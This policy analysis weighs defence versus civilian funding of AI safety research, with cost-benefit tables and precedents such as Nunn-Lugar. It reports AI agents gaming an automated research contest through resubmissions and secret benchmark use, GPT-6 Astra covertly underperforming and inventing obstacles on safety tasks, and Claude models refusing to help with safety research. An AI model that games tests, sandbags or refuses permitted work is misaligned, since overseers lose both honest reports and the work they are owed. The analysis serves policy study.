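Critics of Jones's paper have pointed out that charities recommended by GiveWell, which compares charities by their results, save a life in poor countries for about $5,000, one two-thousandth of $10 million. They ask why the money should not go to fighting malaria instead if the aim is to save lives.

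The usual reply is that $5,000 is what it costs a charity to save a life, while $10 million is the most a government should pay to save one of its own citizens. If AI research cost only $5,000 for each life it saved, it would easily meet the government's standard, which allows spending 2,000 times as much.

This reply works for a defence ministry, whose job is to protect the people who pay for it. If it didn't, the objection would also rule out most defence spending, and most spending on road safety and hospitals in rich countries. But the reply doesn't work for a donor or aid minister who cares equally about everyone. To match the charities, $1 billion of research would have to save 200,000 lives on average. Counting everyone in the world, that means cutting the chance of human extinction by about 1 in 40,000. That is more than 80 times the cut needed to break even, though someone who puts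 the risk at 5% might still think it achievable.

### How much the next billion might do

Jones's rough formula, the curve in the full model and Lee's letter make very different assumptions about how spending affects risk. The table shows the effect of an extra $1 billion under each. Each calculation starts from a 1% risk and, if it depends on current spending, uses the $1.85 billion expected for 2026.

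| Assumption | Cut in risk, per 10 million | Value to Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's curve: a year's GDP removes half of the removable risk | 1.2 | $0.4 billion |
| Jones's rough formula: 1% more spending cuts the risk by 0.01% | 430 | $147 billion |
| Lee's letter: 1% more spending cuts the risk by 1% | 35,000 | $12 trillion |

Estimates range from a loss to a return of 12,000 times the money spent. Jones's curve was designed for economy-wide spending, so it implies that the first billion is hardly more useful than the thousandth billion. This is probably too pessimistic for a field with untried ideas. Lee's assumption is probably too optimistic, as the eighteenfold growth in funding suggested. Economics does not show where the truth lies between the two, so the argument depends on what researchers could do with more money.

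### The Alignment Project

The best recent evidence of demand comes from Britain, whose AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund alignment research anywhere in the world. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund had grown from over £15 million to £27 million by its first awards. Its backers include governments, charities and AI companies, with £5.6 million from OpenAI. Grants can reach £1 million, and sometimes more.

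More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute's staff judged each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. They helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won funding.

About 7% of applicants succeeded. The 41 who were shortlisted and then rejected are the best measure of unmet demand, since their ideas had already passed one review. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 winners, the average grant would be £450,000. At that rate, funding the other 41 would cost about £18 million, and funding every rejected application would cost about £330 million. Both estimates may be too high, because the institute planned a second round, which presumably needs some of the £27 million.

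A defence ministry could therefore easily find uses for tens of millions, but these numbers do not show that the field is ready for billions. They are also a poor measure of quality. Some of the roughly 700 applications that missed the shortlist may have been excellent but unsuited to the programme, and others may have been old projects relabelled as alignment research. Some teams may also have asked several funders to pay for the same work.

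The list of winners does suggest that money can bring in new people. It includes economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives shape behaviour, and a Stanford team that wants to make the results of AI training easier to predict. If grants draw such people into alignment, the supply of researchers is less fixed than Lee's critics feared.

### The danger of too much money

Some alignment researchers think a large increase in public funding would make the field worse. They argue that large budgets attract people who relabel whatever they were already doing. If those people became the majority, they would review one another's papers, advise the officials who award grants and train the students. The field would then reward work that pleases its average member, and newcomers would struggle to find the few people doing something useful.

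The critics compare alignment with cancer research, which grew quickly after politicians declared war on the disease. They say much of the work was poor, but progress continued because clinical trials eventually show whether patients live longer, a final test that alignment lacks.

Others reply that the alignment field is still tiny, with fewer researchers than linguistics, and that secure public posts have helped make France outstanding in mathematics. Machine learning kept making progress as it grew very large, partly because researchers could test their ideas quickly. Researchers can also quickly test many ideas in interpretability and robustness. The critics answer that the problems most likely to kill us don't have quick tests.

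Weak feedback makes bad research harder to weed out, as critics say, but this is a reason to expand carefully rather than to refuse public money. Private money raises the same problem, and there may soon be far more of it. By rough estimates, donors could eventually give $40 billion to $100 billion to AI safety, mostly from wealth tied up in Anthropic shares. People who follow these grants already think the best remaining opportunities are several times less effective than the average project so far. If the donations arrive, another billion from a ministry will achieve less than it would today.

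### When AI systems do the research

Until recently, the obvious limit on AI safety research was the number of people able to do it, but that may be changing. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten known faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks.

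Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read the literature, wrote a short paper proposing a training method, and submitted its code to an automatic monitor. If the code passed, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on several benchmarks and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents could see one another's results and keep trying for up to 48 hours.

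On all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times the size. Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, giving each up to eight hours. The human ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each.

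The contest favoured the agents. The researchers submitted their ideas without being able to test and improve them, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't direct. Even so, the difference in cost is remarkable. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a researcher $150. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day, although the agents also needed chips for the training.

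Chen and colleagues found and excluded cheating by the agents in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and others secretly used benchmark data. These tricks could be caught because the task had fixed rules and a measurable goal, but much of alignment has neither.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI systems doing safety research may make mistakes that neither they nor the people checking them can see, even if the systems are not trying to deceive anyone. The research would look convincing, so a developer might release a dangerous system believing it was safe, and more funding would add to that false confidence.

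### Choosing between ideas

AI systems are much less impressive at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to score research proposals and built a test from 92 pairs in which one proposal was clearly preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would score 77%.

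The human results should also worry anyone who awards grants. When the researchers first scored the proposals alone, they agreed with others only 53% of the time. Agreement reached 68% after they discussed the proposals in pairs, and only for judgements they felt strongly about. Keeping only pairs of proposals with a wide gap in scores raised it to 77%. The models had no such discussion, and in the online debate about *TASTE* one of its authors accepted that it would be fairer to compare the models with pairs of researchers who had talked. With only 92 pairs of proposals, each model's score is also uncertain by about ten points either way.

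An AI model wrote all the proposals, and many answered the same question, so they may have been harder to tell apart than real applications. But if experts working alone do little better than chance on close cases, a ministry that sends each application to one reviewer will waste money. The Alignment Project's slower process, which uses expert reviewers and a board, looks like a sensible expense.

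Another test, *IdeaTaste* (2026), supports the same conclusion as TASTE. It compared more than 90,000 proposals written by AI models with what human researchers in four areas of computing went on to study. The models could identify the right general directions but were much worse at turning them into the specific approaches that people pursued. However, the test measures how closely AI follows human taste, and the researchers may sometimes have chosen badly.

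### Models that hold back

In August 2026, OpenAI staff noticed that GPT-6 Astra was abandoning working solutions and making up obstacles when they used it for safety research. One project stalled for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model. OpenAI published its findings on 4 November, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report from IT之家.

OpenAI's researchers tested the suspicion with pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation. One version looked like safety research and the other like work on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the other. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

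Open refusals explained little of the gap, which was still 5 percentage points when the researchers left them out. It shrank to 0.75 points only when they removed every run in which Astra expressed even a brief ethical doubt in its written reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was trying to obstruct safety research as part of a plan, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. Much safety research involves work that looks harmful, such as training a model to evade its monitors.

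*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the blogger thezvi, collects reactions to the finding in its title. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took it as proof that developers do not understand their models. An OpenAI employee thought Astra was merely uncomfortable with the tasks, and the researcher Neel Nanda replied that an aligned model would have said so. The motive hardly matters to a research funder. A model that does 40% less work on safety tasks without disclosing it wastes the budget, and may also lead researchers to believe that a good idea has failed.

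In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four earlier models for sabotage of safety research and found no confirmed case, though two Claude models often refused to help. An open refusal is much easier to deal with than sabotage, since the researcher can explain the purpose or use another model.

### People, computing power or judgement

For tasks with a clear score, labour is no longer scarce. At $150 an hour, $1 billion would pay about 3,300 full-time researchers for a year. At $4 an hour, it would buy the hours of 125,000, excluding the cost of computing for their experiments. That many would produce more work than any group of people could read.

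Computing power is a tighter limit. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its chips between making AI more capable (50% in the starting case), making it safer (5%) and serving customers (45%). More safety research then has to take chips from customers or from work on capabilities. If a ministry tries to help by buying computing time from a company with no chips to spare, it displaces another customer, and its payment may help the company build more powerful models.

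Gan finds that early safety research is especially valuable because its findings protect people for the rest of the dangerous period. In a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving chips from serving customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance to 51%. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service over the 18-month period. Gan presents these figures as consequences of assumed risks, not as forecasts. They also depend on a regulator who can tell the company how to use its chips, and a research grant does not give a defence ministry that power.

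Judgement is probably the scarcest input to safety research, and it is hard to buy quickly. It is needed to choose problems that matter, design tests that a clever system cannot game, and notice when a convincing result is wrong. Experienced researchers do these things imperfectly, and the best models do them worse. A ministry could spend part of its money on judgement directly, by paying for new benchmarks, teams that replicate experiments, and reviewers with enough time to work out their objections.

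This limits how fast a programme can grow. At AI Forge's first-cycle cap of $1.5 million a project, a budget of $1 billion a year would pay for more than 660 projects, whereas DARPA planned several awards a year. A ministry could start with tens of millions of dollars and expand as it found good reviewers and saw results that other teams could reproduce.

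## How it compares with other security spending

Even a programme that starts with tens of millions of dollars must compete with everything else a defence ministry could buy. The comparison is difficult because ministries seldom work out how many lives a weapon saves or how much it lowers the risk of war.

### Why ministries seldom count lives

The benefits of deterrence are hard to measure. Crash records show how many people survive because of air bags, but when no attack comes, no record shows whether a missile deterred one or none would have come anyway. Counterterrorism has the same problem. In *Understanding the role of deterrence in counterterrorism security*, Morral and Jackson (2009) call deterrence a major factor in whether many security programmes are worth their cost, but say that experts neither understand nor measure it well.

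Military planners start from a war they might have to fight, work out what forces they would need to win it, and ask for the ones they lack. In April 2026 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, told senators that the country needed 200 B-21 bombers, according to Arms Control Today's *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request*. Other officers can check that number against a war plan, but it doesn't measure lives saved per dollar. AI safety research does badly under this method unless someone first lists it as a capability the armed forces need.

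The US Department of Homeland Security, set up after the attacks of 11 September 2001, tried to score risks. It often gave a possible target up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and up to 20 for the likelihood of one, then added the two scores. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, point out that likelihood and loss should be multiplied. Because the department added them, a building that nobody would ever attack could still score 80.

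### Mueller and Stewart's test

John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer, have made the most thorough attempt to apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to security spending. Their formula is

benefit = probability of a successful attack × losses from it × reduction in risk

Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, estimate that yearly American spending on domestic counterterrorism rose by $75 billion in the decade after 9/11, from about $25 billion. Because nobody knows the probability of an attack, they divide the increase by the losses from one attack to find how many attacks the extra spending would have to avert each year to justify its cost.

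| Type of attack | Assumed losses | Attacks the extra spending must avert |
|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood shooting, 2009 | $100 million | 750 a year |
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 150 a year |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 15 a year |
| 9/11 | $200 billion | 3 every 8 years |
| Nuclear bomb in a major port | $1 trillion | 1 every 13 years |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station | $5 trillion | 1 every 67 years |

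These attacks are on top of those that older security measures and a more watchful public would have stopped. Mueller and Stewart assume that those two cut the risk by 45% and that the new spending cut it by another 50%, which they consider generous. On those assumptions, the spending makes sense only if an undefended America would have suffered 300 attacks like the Boston bombing every year.

Mueller and Stewart count 54 cases of Islamist terrorists planning or carrying out violence in the United States in the twelve years after 9/11. Those terrorists killed 19 people, and some of the plots were as small as setting off a grenade in a shopping-centre rubbish bin.

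Mueller and Stewart accept that some counterterrorism spending may be worthwhile. The FBI spent about $3 billion a year on it, which would be worthwhile if the bureau prevented 90% of the damage from one attack like 9/11 every 60 years. Air marshals and full-body scanners together cost nearly as much, but Mueller and Stewart think they hardly reduce the risk. A defence ministry would probably find the method most useful for comparing two things it could buy for the same purpose.

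*Assessing the Costs and Benefits of United States Homeland Security Spending*, an earlier paper by Stewart and Mueller, calculated a cost per life saved. Federal spending on homeland security in 2007 was $32.1 billion higher than in 2001, after inflation. Terrorists had killed an average of 104 people a year in the country between 1970 and 2001, mostly on 9/11 and in the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. Each life saved cost $617 million if the extra money halved that number, $309 million if it ended terrorism, and $64 million if it prevented another 9/11 within six years. Even the lowest of these figures is far above the $1 million to $10 million per life that American agencies usually accept, and smoke alarms save a life for about $200,000.

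### Objections to the test

The number of lives saved is the weakest part of these calculations, because Stewart and Mueller had to assume it. The 54 cases leave out would-be terrorists who gave up before making a plan. Mueller and Stewart reply that a determined attacker could easily find an unguarded target, and that there were few plots even in the months after 9/11, before most of the new security was in place. They also doubt that officials foiled many large plots in secret. Dana Priest of the Washington Post asked for examples, even in general terms, and got none.

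Violent groups also change their behaviour when defences hamper them, as Jackson (2007) warns in *Assessing the Benefits of Homeland Security Efforts*, so a measure that works in its first year may do little in its fifth. A more recent paper, *Partitioning the Expected Value of Countermeasures with an Application to Terrorism*, offers a way to separate the value of deterring an attack from the value of making it less likely to succeed or less harmful. That would help fill the gap in Mueller and Stewart's method, but an analyst would still need a good model of how the attacker thinks.

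Another objection is that averages hide rare disasters. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, took a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007, removed 9/11, and fitted curves to the rest. They estimated an 11–35% chance of at least one attack of that size during the period, so 9/11 was not a freak event. On one of their curves, an attack ten times as deadly is only about 25 times as rare, so a few huge attacks account for much of the expected harm.

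This weakens any argument that relies on 9/11 being an aberration, but it does not justify the $75 billion. Even a 35% chance over 40 years means about one such attack every 90 years, anywhere in the world. If the curve extends to attacks of any size, those at least as large as 9/11 would be, on average, 3.5 times as deadly as 9/11. Assuming damage rises in line with deaths, the expected losses are about $7.5 billion a year worldwide, a tenth of the extra American spending. The main gap in this calculation is nuclear terrorism, since the database contains no nuclear attacks.

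Some people think a death from terrorism should count for more than other deaths because it spreads fear. A study for the Department of Homeland Security suggested doubling the usual value of a life, to about $15 million. The Cato Institute's *Countering Terrorism in the United States* (2017) applies that figure to the $72 billion the government spent on domestic counterterrorism in 2016, and finds that the spending would have had to prevent 4,800 deaths that year to justify its cost. Islamist terrorists had killed about seven people a year in the United States since 9/11.

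AI safety research does much better by this method, because averting one very large disaster can justify a great deal of spending. Averting a nuclear explosion in New York once every 67 years would justify the whole $75 billion a year, and an AI catastrophe could be far worse. Mueller and Stewart distrust such arguments and accuse officials of "probability neglect", which means concentrating on the worst outcome and forgetting how unlikely it is. The accusation is fair against anyone who argues only from the size of an AI catastrophe. Careful supporters of AI safety research do multiply that size by a probability, but they take the probability from surveys of opinion, whereas Clauset and Woodard based theirs on thousands of past attacks.

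### The Nunn-Lugar programme

The best precedent for using a defence budget to reduce a danger without weapons is the Pentagon's funding to secure the Soviet nuclear arsenal at the end of the Cold War. In August 1991 a coup against the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, failed, and the Soviet Union, which had thousands of nuclear weapons on its territory, began to break up. Two American senators, the Democrat Sam Nunn and the Republican Richard Lugar, feared that someone would steal, sell or use the weapons, and proposed that the Pentagon pay to make them safe.

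The Senate agreed by 86 votes to 8. According to a hostile account by the Cato Institute, the first $400 million came from the Pentagon's operations and maintenance accounts, so the department had to give up other spending. The money paid for destroying weapons, moving them to safer places and guarding them. The United States also paid former weapons scientists to do peaceful research, so that they would not sell their knowledge to other countries. William Perry, a former defence secretary, called the programme "defense by other means", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*.

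When the Soviet Union collapsed, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus inherited the world's third, fourth and eighth largest nuclear arsenals. All three had given them up by November 1996. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* credits the programme with deactivating more than 7,500 warheads in total.

Few defence programmes have results that are so easy to count, but the count doesn't measure how much danger the work averted. Arms-control treaties already required some of the cuts, and Russia might have guarded its remaining weapons adequately without help. American money for scrapping old missiles may also have freed Russian money for new ones.

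Some of the money was wasted. GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005) describes two failed projects in Russia that cost almost $200 million. One was a $95 million plant for disposing of liquid rocket fuel. Russia used the fuel in its commercial space programme instead, and the plant never opened. GAO also found that the Pentagon had no system for reviewing finished projects, so it could not apply the lessons to later ones.

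Russia also kept Americans out of many of the sites they were meant to protect, citing its own national security, and did not pay to maintain the equipment they installed elsewhere. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* reports that the US Department of Energy planned to spend another $171 million on upkeep as a result. Cooperation with Russia's defence ministry ended in 2013, when the underlying agreement expired, and in late 2014 Russia refused further help with securing its weapons-grade uranium and plutonium.

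By then the programme had spread well beyond Russia. It helped Albania destroy its chemical weapons and paid for laboratory safety in Africa and Southeast Asia. From 1997 the State Department and the Department of Energy, rather than the Pentagon, managed and paid for the projects that relied on their own experts. By 2013 all the agencies together were spending about $1.65 billion a year.

Nunn-Lugar shows that a legislature will sometimes let a defence ministry spend money in a rival country, on work that benefits everyone, if the danger is clear enough. The case for AI safety research is harder to make. Soviet missiles had been built to strike America, so they were plainly a defence matter, and engineers already knew how to cut them up, whereas nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI system safe. Access may well be a problem again, though, because outside researchers depend on AI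 companies to let them study the most advanced models, just as American inspectors depended on Russia.

### Other things the money could buy

The Long-Range Standoff Weapon, a nuclear cruise missile for American bombers, is a useful example of major weapons spending because its purpose is to prevent a catastrophe. Arms Control Today puts the cost of buying it at $11.8 billion, up from $9.8 billion two years earlier. If a nuclear war would kill 100 million Americans and each life is valued at $10 million, lowering the chance of such a war by 1 in 85,000 would justify that cost.

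AI safety research passes a break-even test, but so can almost anything connected with nuclear war, so passing does not make it a better purchase than a missile. A new nuclear cruise missile also seems to pass easily, yet the United States already has nuclear missiles in submarines and silos, so a new one may not deter anyone who isn't already deterred. It could even make war more likely, if an enemy mistook an ordinary cruise missile for a nuclear one.

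The White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut $707 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), according to Security Management's *White House Budget Proposal Would Spike Spending for Defense*. CISA is a civilian agency that helps protect government networks and essential services. Keeping the $707 million would pay for itself if it prevented about 3.4% of the nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses that Americans reported in 2025. It is hard to tell whether it would, because much of the loss is fraud, which CISA does little to stop, and the total excludes the damage an attack on the power grid might do.

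The Pentagon contributes to pandemic preparedness through the biological branch of the Nunn-Lugar programme, which helps other countries secure dangerous germs and detect outbreaks. That branch made up nearly 60% of the $358.5 million the Pentagon requested for the programme in 2016, or roughly $215 million. Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans, a loss of over $10 trillion if each life is valued at $10 million. A year of the biological work would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of another such pandemic by about 1 in 47,000.

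| Spending | Cost | Harm addressed | Evidence of effect | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cruise missile | $11.8 billion to buy | Nuclear attack | None that separates it from existing weapons | Whether it adds to deterrence or makes war likelier |
| Cyber defence (the proposed CISA cut) | $707 million | Attacks on networks and essential services | Little; losses are only partly known | How many attacks the money would stop |
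| Pandemic preparedness (Pentagon's biological work) | About $215 million in 2016 | Natural outbreaks and stolen germs | Vaccines and early detection have worked before | Whether they would work against the next disease |
| Nunn-Lugar | $400 million at first, $1.65 billion in 2013 | Theft, sale or use of Soviet weapons | More than 7,500 warheads deactivated | What would have happened without it |
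| Civilian AI safety research | $1 billion a year, as an example | Loss of control and hostile use of AI | Useful tools and early results on small models | How large the risk is and whether research reduces it |

### How the ranking changes

Ranking these options requires guessing how well each one works, and the guesses below deliberately favour the alternatives to AI safety research. Suppose Nunn-Lugar's $1.65 billion a year lowered the yearly chance of a nuclear explosion in New York by 1 in 500. Mueller and Stewart put the cost of such an attack at $5 trillion, so that reduction would be worth $10 billion a year. Suppose the $707 million for CISA prevented a tenth of reported cybercrime losses. For pandemics, this comparison uses the best available estimate, which is Shulman and Thornley's for their $400 billion package, and values each American life at $10 million.

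The estimate for AI safety research starts from Jones's rough formula with a 1% risk. The table shows the effect this gives, along with a tenth and a hundredth of it. It leaves out the cruise missile because nobody can say whether its effect is good or bad.

| Spending | Value to Americans of each dollar spent |
|---|---|
| AI safety research, Jones's rough formula | $147 |
| AI safety research, a tenth of that effect | $15 |
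| Nunn-Lugar | $6 |
| Package against catastrophes, mostly pandemics | $4.50 |
| Cyber defence | $3 |
| AI safety research, a hundredth of that effect | $1.50 |
| Extra homeland security after 9/11, best estimate | $0.02 |

AI safety research still ranks first if its estimated benefit is divided by ten, but if the benefit is divided by a hundred, it ranks above only homeland security. It would still be worth slightly more than it cost, but a minister with limited money should fund the three options ranked above it first. Under the full curve in Jones's model, it would be worth less than it cost.

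The other guesses could also be wrong by a factor of ten. If Nunn-Lugar prevented ten times as much harm as the table assumes, it would overtake AI safety research in the middle case. But the plausible range for AI safety research is far wider than for cyber defence, where total losses limit what a programme could save. A minister who wants a dependable return would choose pandemic preparedness or cyber defence, while one who can accept a high chance of achieving nothing has more reason to choose AI safety research.

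### When one country pays and everyone gains

Anyone can use published research, including countries that paid nothing for it. Suppose a project costs $100 million and is worth $30 million to each of ten countries. Together they would gain $300 million, but none would pay for it alone. Each may also hope that another will pay, so a ministry that considers only the benefit to its own citizens can rationally spend too little.

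The problem is worse for small countries. For the United States, $1 billion of research would break even if it reduced the risk by only about 3 in 10 million. Britain, with about a fifth as many people, would need a reduction of 15 in 10 million, and Estonia would need about 700 in 10 million. The United States is therefore one of the few countries that could justify a large programme from its own interests alone, and Estonia would do better to contribute to another country's programme.

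Published safety research also helps rivals, which may trouble a defence ministry more than helping allies. A method for making AI agents reliable, for example, would also help the Chinese army. But if a Chinese system escaped its developers' control, it could harm Americans, so the United States gains when China's systems are safer. The United States paid for locks and guards at Russian nuclear sites for the same reason.

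Allies can share the cost. Nunn-Lugar began as an American programme, but Congress later allowed the Pentagon to accept money for it from other countries. Nine countries and several European institutions also worked on nuclear safety in Russia under a separate agreement. For AI, allies could set up a shared fund and agree on how much each contributes, so that none benefits without paying.

This is only a partial answer, because allies can agree on contributions and then not make them. NATO's defence ministers adopted a guideline of 2% of GDP in 2006, yet in 2014 the European members and Canada together spent only 1.4%, according to NATO (2026). They reached 2.3% in 2025, after Russia had twice invaded Ukraine. An alliance also leaves out countries such as China and India, which would benefit from the research without paying.

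### Could it count towards NATO's target?

At their 2025 summit in The Hague, NATO's members promised to spend 5% of GDP a year on defence by 2035. At least 3.5% is for core defence, such as troops and weapons, and up to 1.5% is for related spending, such as infrastructure and networks. A finance minister may be more willing to support AI safety research if it counts towards this target.

NATO counts research and development as core defence spending, even when a project never leads to equipment. But the money must be spent specifically to meet the needs of a member's armed forces, its allies' forces or the alliance. When research has both civilian and military uses, only the military part counts, and only if the government can measure or estimate it. Spending on civil defence does not count.

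A ministry could probably count some of the cost of studying attacks on a language model that its army uses as defence spending. It would struggle to count a general study of why models deceive people, which might matter more. The rules give ministries a reason to describe research as more military than it is, or to choose more military projects. A NATO-managed trust fund might avoid this problem, since payments into approved funds count, but every NATO member would have to approve the fund.

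The 1.5% for related spending looks more promising. Its stated purposes include defending networks, preparing civilians for emergencies and encouraging innovation, and research on AI security could plausibly serve all three. The Atlantic Council's *NATO needs to define the substance of its 1.5 percent pledge* estimates the sum at about $825 billion a year for the whole alliance, but criticises the summit for not settling what counts towards it. The think tank would include military uses of AI that strengthen NATO's defences, along with some private spending on infrastructure and networks.

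The Heritage Foundation's *NATO's 1.5 Percent Infrastructure Target* (2026) warns that loose rules invite "creative accounting" by politicians who want credit for defence spending while paying for unrelated projects at home. It recommends limiting the category to things that clearly help NATO to operate, such as ports, railways and telephone networks free of Chinese equipment. RUSI's *Sustainability for Resilience* (2026), a notice from a British defence think tank, similarly warns that without clear rules the money could be lost to bureaucracy.

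Governments could easily abuse an AI safety category in this way. They could relabel existing university grants as defence-related, or claim credit for tests that AI companies already pay for, and report higher spending without funding any new experiments. NATO could prevent this by counting only new public money for named projects that protect networks or services its members depend on.

In practice, the sums are too small to interest many finance ministers. For Britain, 1.5% of GDP is about £45 billion a year, and the Alignment Project's £27 million is less than a thousandth of that. A ministry that needs to raise its spending quickly will get much closer to NATO's target by building a new port, because the target counts spending regardless of how much danger it removes.

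## Defence ministry or civilian agency

A government that has decided to spend more on AI safety research must also decide which department pays for it and which picks the projects, which can be two different departments.

### The case for defence

The US defence department accounts for about 60% of federal research and development spending. *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2022) calls it the world's largest single research investor and notes that it was an early customer for jet engines, cryptography and the internet. A sum large enough to transform AI safety research would be a tiny share of its budget.

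Supporters also think that defence money is politically safer. The president's budget request for 2027 would cut the National Science Foundation (NSF) from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion, according to Liu (2026), in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. The same request would greatly increase the defence department's research and development budget but cut its basic research. Congress kept NSF at $8.8 billion for 2026, although the president had asked for a similar cut. Civilian science is more exposed to a hostile president, but a large defence budget doesn't protect all defence research.

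Another attraction is the way DARPA works. It hires scientists and engineers from universities and companies as programme managers, usually for three to five years. A manager proposes a problem, persuades the agency's director to back it, picks the teams and can stop paying those that miss their targets. No committee has to agree on each project, so a manager can support an idea that most reviewers would reject. The short terms also bring in people with fresh knowledge, which helps in a field where methods change within months.

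The DARPA model fits AI safety less well in other respects. Baig and colleagues found that safety researchers often disagree about which proposals are good, so a programme built on one person's judgement will reflect that person's taste. DARPA makes up for bad choices by ending projects that fail, but the hardest alignment problems have no quick test for failure. Civilian agencies can also copy the model. The US energy and health departments have each set up an agency based on it, and Britain has done the same with its Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which answers to the science ministry and has committed £59 million to a programme on AI safety.

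Defence ministries own supercomputers and have intelligence on hostile states that civilians lack. An official who has read secret reports about attacks on AI systems could fund a general study of the weakness involved without revealing why. But other bodies have some of the same advantages. The US Department of Energy has national security laboratories and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In September 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, as its interim director.

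A ministry that relies on AI also needs it to be reliable for its own purposes, so it might keep funding safety research when public interest fades. The Pentagon's current leaders do not seem to feel that need strongly. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said in a January 2026 speech that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment", KJZZ reports. Officials who believe that are more likely to cut safety research than to defend it.

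### Sparing the companies a choice

One argument for defence funding, made in online discussions of AI safety, is that safety research puts AI companies at a competitive disadvantage. A company has limited money, electricity and computing power, and whatever it uses for safety it cannot use to make its models more capable. Campaigners who insist that companies do all the safety research are therefore asking them to fall behind their rivals, and this has made some companies hostile to safety campaigners. If the defence department did the research, companies would not have to choose between safety and capability, and they could still do their own safety work.

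The usual reply is that the choice is less stark, because safety work often improves the product. OpenAI found this when it had to deal with a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. Software engineers have also learned that security is hard to add to a finished program. If the same is true of AI, safety researchers need to work beside the people who build the models, and an outside team might spend a year perfecting a method that does not fit the next model.

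The argument is a reason for someone other than the companies to pay, but a science ministry would spare them the choice just as well. In its original form, the argument was also for the department doing the research itself, which would fall outside the proposal. And companies might respond to public funding by cutting their own safety teams, leaving the public to pay for work that was already happening.

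### The case for civilian agencies

A civilian agency does not have to connect its research to the armed forces. If a hospital's chatbot gives dangerous advice, a science ministry can fund a study of the problem because patients might be harmed. A defence official considering the same study would have to explain how it relates to defence, and would probably prefer a proposal with a more obvious connection.

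Civilian science agencies also rely more on peer review. NSF normally sends each proposal to several outside experts and publishes the criteria they use. The process takes months and tends to favour cautious ideas from established researchers, which is why people admire DARPA's alternative of letting one programme manager choose. But several reviewers are less likely than one manager to overlook a proposal's strengths or flaws, and a rejected applicant can read their comments and try again.

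Civilian programmes are easier for foreigners to join. The British institute's Alignment Project drew applications from 42 countries, whereas AI Forge, DARPA's joint programme with NSF, funds only American institutions. Because an AI system built in any country could cause harm in all of them, a funder has an advantage if it can pay the best team anywhere.

Civilian bodies may also win AI companies' trust more easily. An institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees or the law requires it. A French or Chinese company would have obvious reasons not to give the American military its best model. American companies are less wary, since many already sell to the Pentagon, and some members of Congress want to make access mandatory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a bill introduced in November 2026 would require developers to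 give the National Security Agency, which is part of the defence department, access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or weapons. The bill's sponsor argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace such reviews.

That is a good reason to involve a security agency in testing for weapons risks, but it has little bearing on who should fund a published study of why models deceive people, because nobody needs a security clearance for that work.

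Civilian status doesn't guarantee that an agency will put safety first, either. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have discussed moving the US centre that tests AI models out of the Commerce Department, because a department devoted to economic growth might not want to hear that a profitable product is dangerous. The Departments of Energy, State and War were possible destinations.

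### What public research returns

Economists have measured the economic effects of defence and civilian research. Their results do not measure safety, but they are the best evidence on whether the funder affects how widely research spreads.

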